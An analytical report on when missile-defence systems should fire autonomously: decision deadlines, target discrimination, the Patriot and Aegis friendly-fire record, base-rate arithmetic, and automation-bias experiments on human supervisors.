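Ten interceptors that can each reach any of ten missiles can be assigned to them in ten billion ways. No known method quickly finds the best plan in every large case, but computers can find good plans fast and revise them as missiles appear, turn or explode. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches, each within reach of several orbital interceptors. They also expect the defence to have to choose which missiles to leave for later layers.

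Engineers have tried to quantify when people should hand decisions to machines. In a US Naval Postgraduate School project, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided the time an incoming threat allows among the steps of the kill chain and ran simulations. They assigned the decisions to people in a low-stress scenario, to people with AI help in two moderate ones, and to a fully automated system in the high-stress one. They did not simulate several engagements at once, leaving that for later work, so their results apply more to short deadlines than to saturation.

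### Where a person can still decide

Even when there is no time to approve each shot, people can make decisions at other points.

The earliest point at which people can make decisions about firing is when they write the firing rules, which takes no time from the battle. For Golden Dome, much of that work seems not to have begun. Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the contracts awarded so far and found some for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules connecting sensors to weapons or for testing whether those rules work.

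A commander can also change the operating mode after a warning. If satellites report a glider launch 2,000 kilometres away, an officer has several minutes to ask about friendly aircraft and decide whether to put a battery into automatic mode. The officer is then responding to an actual attack, even if the computer chooses every shot. Changing the mode after a warning is little use against a missile in its boost phase, because a person would have to enable the orbital interceptors before the launch. During a crisis, that order would rest on intelligence about what an enemy might be about to do.

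Once tracks appear, a person can approve the interception of a whole salvo. Deciding about forty missiles need not take forty times as long as deciding about one, provided the display shows clearly where they came from and which tracks look doubtful. The approval should cover the group and let the computer assign interceptors to missiles, because those assignments will change. It also needs limits, such as a region of origin and an expiry time, because otherwise the computer could add an unrelated object to the target list.

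For similar reasons, an approval should usually cover repeat shots at the same target. If an interceptor misses the glider at 40 kilometres and a second must hit it at least 10 kilometres away, the crew has about seven seconds to notice the miss and fire again. However, Defence IQ quotes an assessment that hypersonic missiles may be detected too late for more than one attempt.

An operator's last chance to intervene is to veto the system's action. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre that studies air power, calls this "management by exception". It prefers "management by consent", in which operators approve each action, because this keeps them engaged, but it accepts management by exception when there is almost no time left.

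The operator could still use that veto after launch. An interceptor's flight takes 22 seconds in the glider case and 6 in the sea-skimming one, but more than two minutes in the orbital one. In the orbital case, a defence could fire as soon as it had an aiming point, and a person could spend the first minute or so of the flight checking the target and command the interceptor to miss if something was wrong. The check would then not reduce the interceptor's reach. A mistaken launch would still waste an interceptor and open a gap in the defence, and the method depends on a link that works under attack. But the American Physical Society panel expects boost-phase interceptors to steer with the help of outside sensors, so most designs would need a link of some kind anyway.

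### Which defences must fire on their own

Speed alone justifies autonomy for each shot in fewer designs than the general claim implies.

| Defence | What a person has time for | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in space against a few long-range missiles in midcourse | Each engagement, with minutes to spare | Human approval |
| Ground battery against one or two gliders | Each target, if the radar sees them early | Faster approval |
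| Ground battery against a large raid | The raid as a group, then a veto | Autonomous pairing and firing after approval |
| Ship against one sea-skimming missile | A quick yes or no, or a veto | Faster approval, with automatic fire if detection is late |
| Ship against several sea-skimming missiles | A choice of mode beforehand, then a veto | Autonomy for each shot |
| Orbital interceptors against liquid-fuel missiles | Approval of the salvo, if the fleet is large enough | Faster approval or autonomy, depending on the budget |
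| Orbital interceptors against solid-fuel missiles | Enabling the system beforehand, then perhaps an abort in flight | Autonomy for each shot, unless the fleet more than doubles |

In the rows that need autonomy, the deadline is too short to wait for a person's approval. Porter would also remove a supervisor with a veto, which the deadline alone does not require.

A government can also decline to build a weapon that works only without human approval. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) would leave out space-based interceptors because they consider them expensive, easy to circumvent and likely to provoke rivals. If they are right, the design for which speed most justifies autonomy is also one of the least useful.

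## How reliably automated defences tell missiles from other objects

When there is no time for a person to approve a shot, the defence relies on software to recognise the target. The software can miss a real missile or mistake something harmless for one. Engineers can trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence the software needs to call a track hostile. If it needs less, the defence misses fewer missiles but fires at more aircraft. A claim that a system catches 99 per cent of missiles therefore means little without a figure for how often it fires at other things.

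### How software classifies a track

Speed and height are the most useful clues when they are extreme. The glider in the earlier example flew at 2.4 kilometres a second, 30 kilometres up. An airliner cruises at about a tenth of that speed and a third of that height, so software is unlikely to confuse the two. A ballistic missile can be recognised by its arc, and according to MIT Technology Review, Patriot can tell some types of missile apart and work out where they will land. Cruise missiles and drones are harder to identify because many fly no faster than ordinary aircraft. Heading is of limited help because a jet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships, as an attacking missile does.

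The strength of a radar echo depends on an object's size, shape, material and angle to the beam, so a single echo is poor evidence of what the object is. A radar with fine resolution can also measure an object's length, and the echo's flicker may reveal a propeller, a spin or a tumble. Infrared sensors compare an object's brightness at several wavelengths to estimate its temperature. In space, a thin balloon changes temperature faster than a heavy warhead.

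A valid reply to the radar's friend-or-foe challenge is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder that sends the reply may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. Airliners reply in an unencrypted civil mode, which an enemy can imitate.

The usual way to combine such clues is to work in odds:

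odds of a missile after the clues = odds before × *L1* × *L2* × …

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often missiles produce that clue than harmless objects do. If missiles show a certain speed 50 times as often and fail to answer the challenge four times as often, the two clues together raise the odds that the object is a missile 200-fold. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent. A damaged aircraft flying home may be off its planned route and have a dead transponder because of the same damage, so multiplying those two ratios would count the damage twice.

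### Decoys, jamming and spoofing

A decoy gives the sensors a second object that looks like the warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. Debris can act as a decoy by accident. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Iraq's Scuds broke up in flight in 1991, whereas the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 stayed in one piece and were easier targets in that respect. Light decoys are of little use to a glider because it flies in the atmosphere.

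Jamming hides a missile's radar echo in noise. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance because the radar pulse has to travel to the missile and back, while the signal from a jammer on the missile travels only one way and weakens with the square. As the missile approaches, the echo therefore strengthens faster than the jamming, and the radar eventually detects the missile, but later than it would have without jamming. If jamming halved the detection range in the earlier glider example, the time for a decision would fall from about 4 minutes 25 seconds to less than two minutes.

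Spoofing feeds the defence false information. A device on a drone can record a radar's pulse and send back a delayed copy, which creates a track where there is no object. An attacker can also make a drone transmit an airliner's code. Forging the encrypted reply that identifies friendly military aircraft is much harder, but an enemy who jams the exchange makes those aircraft seem not to reply, which might lead the defenders to shoot them down.

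### What AI adds

A classifier, which is software trained on labelled recordings, can weigh hundreds of small features at once. It should help most with patterns that are hard to write down as rules, such as the difference between the flicker of a drone's rotors and a bird's wings. But it cannot recover information that the sensors never received, so if two balloons look the same at every wavelength the defence can measure, better software will not show which one holds the warhead.

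Public argument about AI in weapons has mostly concerned large language models, which are an unlikely tool for telling missiles from other objects. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon official, argue that software running on a weapon needs a narrow, well-bounded function. They find it unclear what a language model would add, and say it would greatly expand the testing needed to prove that the weapon works. A classifier that sorts radar returns into a handful of classes has far fewer possible outputs to check than a language model does. CNAS (2026) adds that general-purpose models are prone to new kinds of failure and vulnerable to manipulation.

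Horowitz said on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon was not using them that way or discussing it. If so, evidence on whether a missile defence can recognise a missile has to come from the narrow software it uses and from the record of earlier systems.

### The accident record

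Five well-documented failures involve Aegis or Patriot. In four, the defenders fired at the wrong object, and in the fifth, Patriot failed to fire at a missile.

| Case | Who or what fired | The machine's error | People's error | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain authorised the shot | None in the track itself | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | 290 |
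| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Nobody fired | A clock error made it lose a Scud | The Army had not told crews how often to restart it | 28 |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot, in a largely automatic procedure | It classed the aircraft as a missile | The crew trusted the classification | 2 |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, in automatic mode | It reported a missile that did not exist | An order to ready the launchers set off the shot | 1 |
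| USS Gettysburg and a US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | The captain decided to fire | Friend-or-foe and data-link faults | The crew took the jet for a cruise missile | 0 |

The Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used. The airliner climbed and transmitted a civil code, and Aegis tracked it correctly, but sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship. One of them had also picked up a military transponder reply, which probably came from an aircraft still on the ground. The ship fired at the airliner about seven minutes after take-off, and the Navy's inquiry put much of the blame on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

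The Aegis data were right, as supporters of automation can fairly point out, but the system might still have fired if left alone, because it could have been following a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship. The case does show that requiring human approval doesn't always prevent a mistaken shootdown. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, examines it alongside the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Human crews fired in all three cases, killing 764 people in total.

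The Patriot system at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. As a result, the radar searched for the incoming Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position. According to an official report quoted by The Register (2004), the system failed to track or intercept the missile, which hit an Army barracks. Corrected software arrived the next day.

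In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main role was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. The software classed a returning Tornado aircraft as a radar-homing missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts the time for a decision at less than 10 seconds.

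The friend-or-foe check should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but the Defense Science Board found that this equipment "performed very poorly" throughout the campaign, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries were also badly connected to other radars, so crews often had no second source to consult.

The F/A-18 was shot down for a different reason. In Hawley's later account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The interceptor flew to the predicted location and switched on its seeker, which found the jet instead of a missile. A rule against firing at anything slower than a missile would not have protected the pilot, because the false track had a missile's speed and path. Hawley's 2007 report had described the jet itself as misclassified. A better classifier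 might prevent that error, but a false track calls for cleaner radar data or confirmation from another sensor.

Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army instead taught crews to trust the system "without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had atrophied. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the second engagement. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

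The Gettysburg shootdown came hours after the American carrier group's first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen, during a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how several checks failed. The ship's friend-or-foe system was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know. Its data link kept dropping out, a radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and a helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage. The ship's crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and a second passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet.

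The Navy's investigators held the captain responsible because the available information, taken as a whole, did not justify the shot. They also found wider causes, including that the cruiser had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning colleagues did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

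The Gettysburg case is the clearest example of why it is wrong to multiply the error rates of identification checks as if they were independent. A friend-or-foe reply, a position report over the data link and a second radar should provide three separate chances to recognise a friendly jet, but all three were degraded at the same time that night.

### Successful interceptions and the 2026 Iran war

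Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes, which other sensors had observed, and one probable success. The Board called the missile defence a substantial success, though it noted that the missiles were relatively slow.

The figures from more recent attacks are similar, but they come from the defenders. Qatar said air defences stopped 18 of 19 missiles in an Iranian attack on the Al-Udeid air base, according to the defence publisher Janes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles. It said it had intercepted all but five, which fell in the sea, along with 195 of 209 drones (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). In June, American forces said they had stopped six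 of seven missiles fired at Kuwait and Bahrain and that the seventh had fallen short (OPB, *U.S. military says it shot down Iranian drones launched toward Gulf allies*, 2026).

Success rates claimed during a war may later be revised down. The Register recounts that Patriot's estimated success rate against Scuds in 1991 fell from 40–50 per cent to 5–10 per cent. Eight years after that war, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, were still reviewing the dispute between the Army's studies and two critics at MIT. The figures for 2026 also count only objects that the defenders detected. They therefore leave out drones like the Iranian one that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, which no radar had picked up, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6*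 (2026). They exclude shots at friendly aircraft or at nothing as well.

The war has had friendly fire too, but little that clearly involves automated defences. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, the first official statement blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was the leading suspect. Iranian pilots have since claimed that their own raid caused the confusion, according to a second *Iran conflict 2026* article by Binnie (2026). Slayton's (2026) *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* quotes the military's preliminary assessment that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Both incidents seem to have been pilots' mistakes.

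An explosion involving a Patriot interceptor injured 32 people in Bahrain on 9 March, according to Landay, Pell and Hartman's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*. Bahrain says the Patriot intercepted an Iranian drone that would otherwise have killed many people, as Mills (2026) reports in *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* calls a drone impact less likely, partly because the researchers found no drone debris. Even if they are right, the interceptor may have malfunctioned on its way to a real target, so the case is weak evidence about target discrimination.

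### Why an alarm means more in a barrage

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how many real missiles there are among the tracks, which statisticians call the base rate. Let *b* be the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the chance that the software detects a hostile one and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm about a harmless one. Then

chance that an alarm is right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

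Suppose the software detects 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for missiles. The table shows the results for 100,000 tracks in a barrage, one in ten of which is a missile, and for 100,000 tracks in peacetime, only one of which is a missile.

| | Barrage | Peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 10,000 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | 9,900 | About 1 |
| False alarms | 900 | About 1,000 |
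| **Chance that an alarm is right** | **About 92%** | **About 0.1%** |

The same software can therefore be safe enough to fire by itself in a barrage but unsafe in peacetime. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to less than one in a million to make a peacetime alarm as trustworthy as one in the barrage. They could instead use independent sensors of the same quality to confirm the alarm. If a second sensor also detects a missile, the chance that the peacetime alarm is right rises to about 9 per cent, and if a third does too, it rises to about 91 per cent.

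Patriot's record in 2003 shows the effect. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two, or roughly one in 20,000, a rate about 200 times lower than the 1 per cent in the example. But there were only nine enemy missiles to engage, so 2 of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, and noted that 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. It concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to that war, and recommended more control by operators, better friend-or-foe equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

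Hawley makes a similar distinction. He accepts near-autonomous operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, where trusting the machine too little could be as harmful as trusting it too much. The reaction to the 2003 shootdowns was too restrictive for missile defence. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and Hawley says there was often too little time to get that approval for a ballistic missile. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came.

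An airliner has the same 1 per cent chance of being mistaken for a missile in a barrage as in peacetime, and the table has nearly as many false alarms in the barrage (900) as in peacetime (about 1,000). Firing in a barrage also stops thousands of real missiles, but commanders who switch to automatic fire still need to clear the airspace, or at least keep friendly aircraft to corridors where the weapon may not shoot.

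This calculation also helps to reconcile Guetlein's sliding scale with Michael's gradation. An alarm is more likely to be right during a larger attack, and a shot can be justified at a lower probability if a mistake would do less harm. At the earlier threshold of about 0.1 per cent, a peacetime alarm would be borderline, but the defence should not fire on that alarm alone if the object might be an airliner.

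Choosing the right base rate is difficult. The Gettysburg was under attack, but a jet on its way to land on the carrier was flying where friendly aircraft are common. A crew or a program that applied the odds for the whole Red Sea would have been too ready to fire. The defence should also avoid estimating the base rate from its own radar tracks alone, because interference or spoofing that creates forty false missiles looks like a barrage. Satellites that detect the heat of real launches would be a safer trigger for automatic fire.

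A trained classifier can report much more confidence in an alarm than is justified. Engineers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of each class, because software trained on one missile per 100,000 examples would learn little about missiles. In peacetime, a classifier trained this way might report 99 per cent confidence when only about one in a thousand such alarms is correct. Engineers can correct the figure if they know how rare missiles actually are, but an operator who sees only "99 per cent" cannot tell whether they have done so.

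### What tests can show

False alarms are easier to measure than misses because harmless aircraft are plentiful. Operators can run a defence's software on ordinary air traffic with the weapons disconnected and count how often it would have fired. If there are no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million tracks without a false alarm, which is feasible because airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day. But peacetime traffic includes few damaged bombers, jammed transponders or aircraft fleeing an attack, which are the cases most likely to cause a mistake in war.

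There is far less data on real hypersonic missiles. If a defence recognises ten out of ten in flight tests, its true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent would take 59 successes in a row, and showing at least 99 per cent would take 299. Simulations can provide that many trials cheaply, but they contain only the decoys and manoeuvres that their designers thought of.

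The confidence figures hold only if future attacks resemble the tests, and an enemy who learns how the defence works will try to attack in ways the tests didn't cover. A separate team can find some weaknesses first by designing new decoys and jamming against each version of the software. The team's success rate would be a more useful measure than the software's score on a fixed set of targets, though it would still depend on how well the team imitates the enemy.

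Patriot's history suggests that armies can also fail to act on what tests reveal. After 2003 the Army changed the software, and in 2006 it ran a limited operational test of the new version. Hawley's 2007 report found that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers in the test had not been trained well enough for the results to be a fair measure of the new version. The request to release it nevertheless mostly ignored the problems with human performance. Hawley found that the Army had for years assumed operators would make up for the software's known errors in classifying tracks, and had never tested whether they could. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

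The Navy did not discover a fault in its ships' friend-or-foe identification until they were in combat. After the Gettysburg shootdown, officials said the fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. By then, more than 30 of its warships had taken part in sustained fighting, which supplied the kind of data that tests had not. The war with Iran has added recordings of hundreds of ballistic missiles and drones. Engineers can use these recordings to improve defences against similar weapons, but the recordings are little help against gliders.

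## Whether a supervising operator can catch the machine's mistakes

As a compromise, most rules for defensive weapons let the machine fire as long as a person can stop it. The Pentagon exempts many such weapons from senior review, and some critics accept Phalanx partly because a sailor can override it. But if the machine targets an airliner by mistake, the supervisor can protect it only by recognising the error and stopping the shot in time.

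### The five steps of a veto

To stop a mistaken shot, an operator has to notice the track, understand what the machine is about to do, doubt it, decide to intervene, and act. If the operator fails at any step, the shot goes ahead. An operator who succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each step will stop about 59 per cent of mistakes (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To stop 90 per cent of mistakes, the operator would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time at each step.

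An operator needs information to notice and understand a mistake, and a working control to act on it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on the phrase "human in the loop", similarly distinguishes a loop that keeps someone informed from one through which they control a machine. It argues that describing a person as in or on the loop tells readers little about how much control or oversight there is. To doubt the computer, the operator also needs a reason to disagree with it, such as a radio call from a pilot or a conflicting reading from another sensor.

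Suppose 35 seconds pass between the first tracks and the last moment for a veto, and one operator divides the time equally.

| Tracks | Seconds for each track | Seconds for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With 20 tracks, the operator has less than the three seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation considers necessary for even a basic grasp of a situation. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of when drivers overrule automated cars, cites a similar average of 2.5 to 3 seconds for drivers to take over. A missile operator with years of practice may react faster than a driver, but has 20 tracks to think about rather than one car.

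An operator can focus on the doubtful tracks, and if only two of the 20 look doubtful, each can have 17.5 seconds. But someone or something must first pick out those two, and the false track that led Patriot to shoot down an American jet in 2003 looked like an ordinary ballistic missile.

More operators would also help. Twelve people sharing 20 tracks would have 21 seconds for each track, while two people would have 3.5. Dan Wald suggests that AI could cut a crew from a dozen to two, but that would use up much of the time that automation saves. Major General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile and space programmes, told Defense News in March 2025 that Golden Dome would need more autonomous systems and fewer operators.

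One order to cease fire is quicker than 20 separate vetoes. But if 19 of the 20 tracks are missiles and the other is an aircraft, that order protects the aircraft by leaving all 19 missiles to the next layer of defence, if there is one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias mainly affects whether a supervisor doubts the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting that a friendly aircraft is hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A supervisor could make either error, but the aircraft-identification experiments below tested only errors of commission.

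An early military example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy was redesigning so that operators could redirect it in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a test in which 64 engineering students used a printed table of missiles and targets to choose which missile to send to a new target. The students first had about 90 minutes of training and passed a qualifying quiz. Each then made one choice with the computer's ranked suggestions and one without. For half of the students, the suggestions were wrong because the algorithm could not account for a piece of intelligence those students had received.

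The suggestions made the students faster but not more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, but took about as long in both cases, so the conflicting intelligence doesn't seem to have prompted them to stop and check. The task resembles a supervisor's in that the students had information the computer lacked. But they had no experience with weapons, and each made only two decisions.

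In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate was about 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

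These figures measure how much participants relied on the machine's advice rather than how often they made mistakes, because changing an answer was often correct. Participants had correctly identified only about 53 per cent of the aircraft in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so it was fairly sensible for them to take advice from a system described as well tested. An experienced crew would have better grounds for disagreeing with the machine.

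*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the closest of these samples to a military crew. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the others. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates of following it were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the others.

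The cadets also did better in practice, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The gap in automation bias persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military education could plausibly explain this, but the cadets had chosen the academy and differed from the public in other ways, so the experiment can't show that training caused the gap.

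| Experiment | Resemblance to an air-defence crew | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | A weapon decision, with information the computer lacked | Students with 90 minutes' training |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Aircraft identification in seconds | Ordinary adults, many of them close to guessing |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | The same task, with future officers | No air-defence experience, and one aircraft at a time |

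None of the three reproduced a long night watch, a frightened team or a screen full of missiles. Research outside the military suggests that expertise and responsibility help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Yet the Patriot crews of 2003 were doing their own jobs, with lives at stake, and still trusted wrong classifications because the Army had taught them to trust the system.

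### Time pressure and reliable machines

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias grows as the time to decide shrinks. The group cites an earlier paper by Cummings, but the Tomahawk test timed the students' decisions without varying how long they had, so it cannot show this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, added time pressure. Under that pressure, participants gave in to wrong advice no more often, but their answers moved further towards it and became less accurate. The AI's help also seemed to offset some of the overall accuracy lost by rushing. These results are hard to apply to a veto, because an operator can't move part of the way towards firing.

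A more reliable machine can also make its supervisor less alert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Adam Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear power check less when they have accurate automated help and become less likely to notice when it fails.

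A more reliable machine can be safer even if its operator becomes complacent. Suppose one machine makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its shots and its operator catches 60 per cent of those mistakes, so 0.4 per cent of shots are uncaught mistakes. If a better machine makes a mistake in only 0.1 per cent of its shots, the figure falls to 0.08 per cent even if a complacent operator catches only a fifth of them. The better machine's safety does, however, depend less on the operator and more on testing.

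### When people reject a correct machine

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is discarding a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. The crew of the Vincennes made this kind of mistake when they overlooked correct Aegis data showing that the airliner was climbing. A supervisor who distrusts a missile defence too much may veto a shot at a real missile.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures would make distrust far more common than automation bias, but they probably overstate it. They appear to count everyone who kept their first answer, including people who had already answered correctly. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. If all of these were real rejections, the cadets disagreed with nearly nine-tenths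 of the correct advice, which is unlikely given how well they had done in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Adding an operator can be harmful even if they veto fairly few justified shots. Suppose an operator stops 60 per cent of mistaken shots but also 2 per cent of justified ones. The table applies these rates to the alarms in the earlier example of a barrage and an ordinary day.

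| | Barrage | Peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9,900 | About 1 |
| False alarms | 900 | About 1,000 |
| Mistaken shots the operator stops | 540 | About 600 |
| Justified shots the operator stops | 198 | About 0.02 |

In peacetime, the operator is clearly worth having. In the barrage, assuming every interceptor would have hit, the operator reduces total harm only if letting a missile through is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a mistaken shot. The defence would do better without the veto if most false alarms are debris, but the veto may well be worth keeping if many are airliners. The rates are invented, and real ones would probably change as the crew became busier.

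### Rubber-stamping and the military's reply

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that in realistic combat, automation bias and short deadlines lead a person on the loop to approve the machine's choices instead of making their own. The group accepts that training and clear displays matter but says neither can make up for a deadline too short for a person to think. It proposes making human approval the default.

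An operator whose approval is required may still give it without question, because the requirement doesn't by itself give them a reason to doubt the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that in some of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They quote a researcher who concluded that such a system is in effect fully automatic if its crew is badly trained.

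Military writers mostly reply that people should exercise judgment earlier or at a higher level. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, argues that direct control of each action loses the speed that makes such machines useful. It proposes that people command the mission and the machine carry it out. This proposal largely concedes that nobody will check each shot. Like firing rules written in advance, it can't take account of what happens later.

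Lozano's answer, given to Defense News, is that the software will have "trigger points" at which it must return a decision to a human. The Army would first list what its operators do and what data they use, then write AI to do much of the same work. JAPCC is more cautious and would require human approval during testing, training and early use, before any move towards greater autonomy.

The critics have good reason to doubt that one person can catch the machine's mistakes across 20 tracks. They go too far if they mean that supervisors almost never overrule a machine, because the cadets usually rejected wrong advice when they had a few seconds and could see the evidence for themselves. A supervised defence has to give its operators that time and evidence during an attack.

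### Designs that might preserve judgment

Letting a person decide when to switch on automatic fire replaces many rushed decisions with one that may allow minutes of thought. The main evidence is a comparison of two American armed services. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy prefers people to make the decisions with Aegis, which is technically similar. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. But both systems have shot down the wrong aircraft, and they have different missions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mode. The person in charge must also know what each setting does, which the officer who readied Patriot's launchers in 2003 did not.

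Protected zones and altitude limits work without anyone reacting. Airliners cruise at about 10 kilometres, so software that forbade firing at anything below 20 kilometres would protect them. This limit would barely hinder a defence that intercepts gliders at 30 kilometres, but a defence against drones or sea-skimming missiles, which fly much lower, could not use it. An enemy who learned the position of a safe corridor could also send a missile along it. The case for such limits rests mostly on geometry, and experience shows that they are not enough by themselves. Patriot units in 2003 had airspace orders meant to prevent friendly fire, but still shot down friendly aircraft.

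A defence could also hold fire on ambiguous tracks unless a person approves. By contrast, a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if it did not give the correct friend-or-foe reply and time was short. Holding fire makes more sense when most unidentified aircraft are harmless, but an attacker could exploit it by making many missiles look ambiguous.

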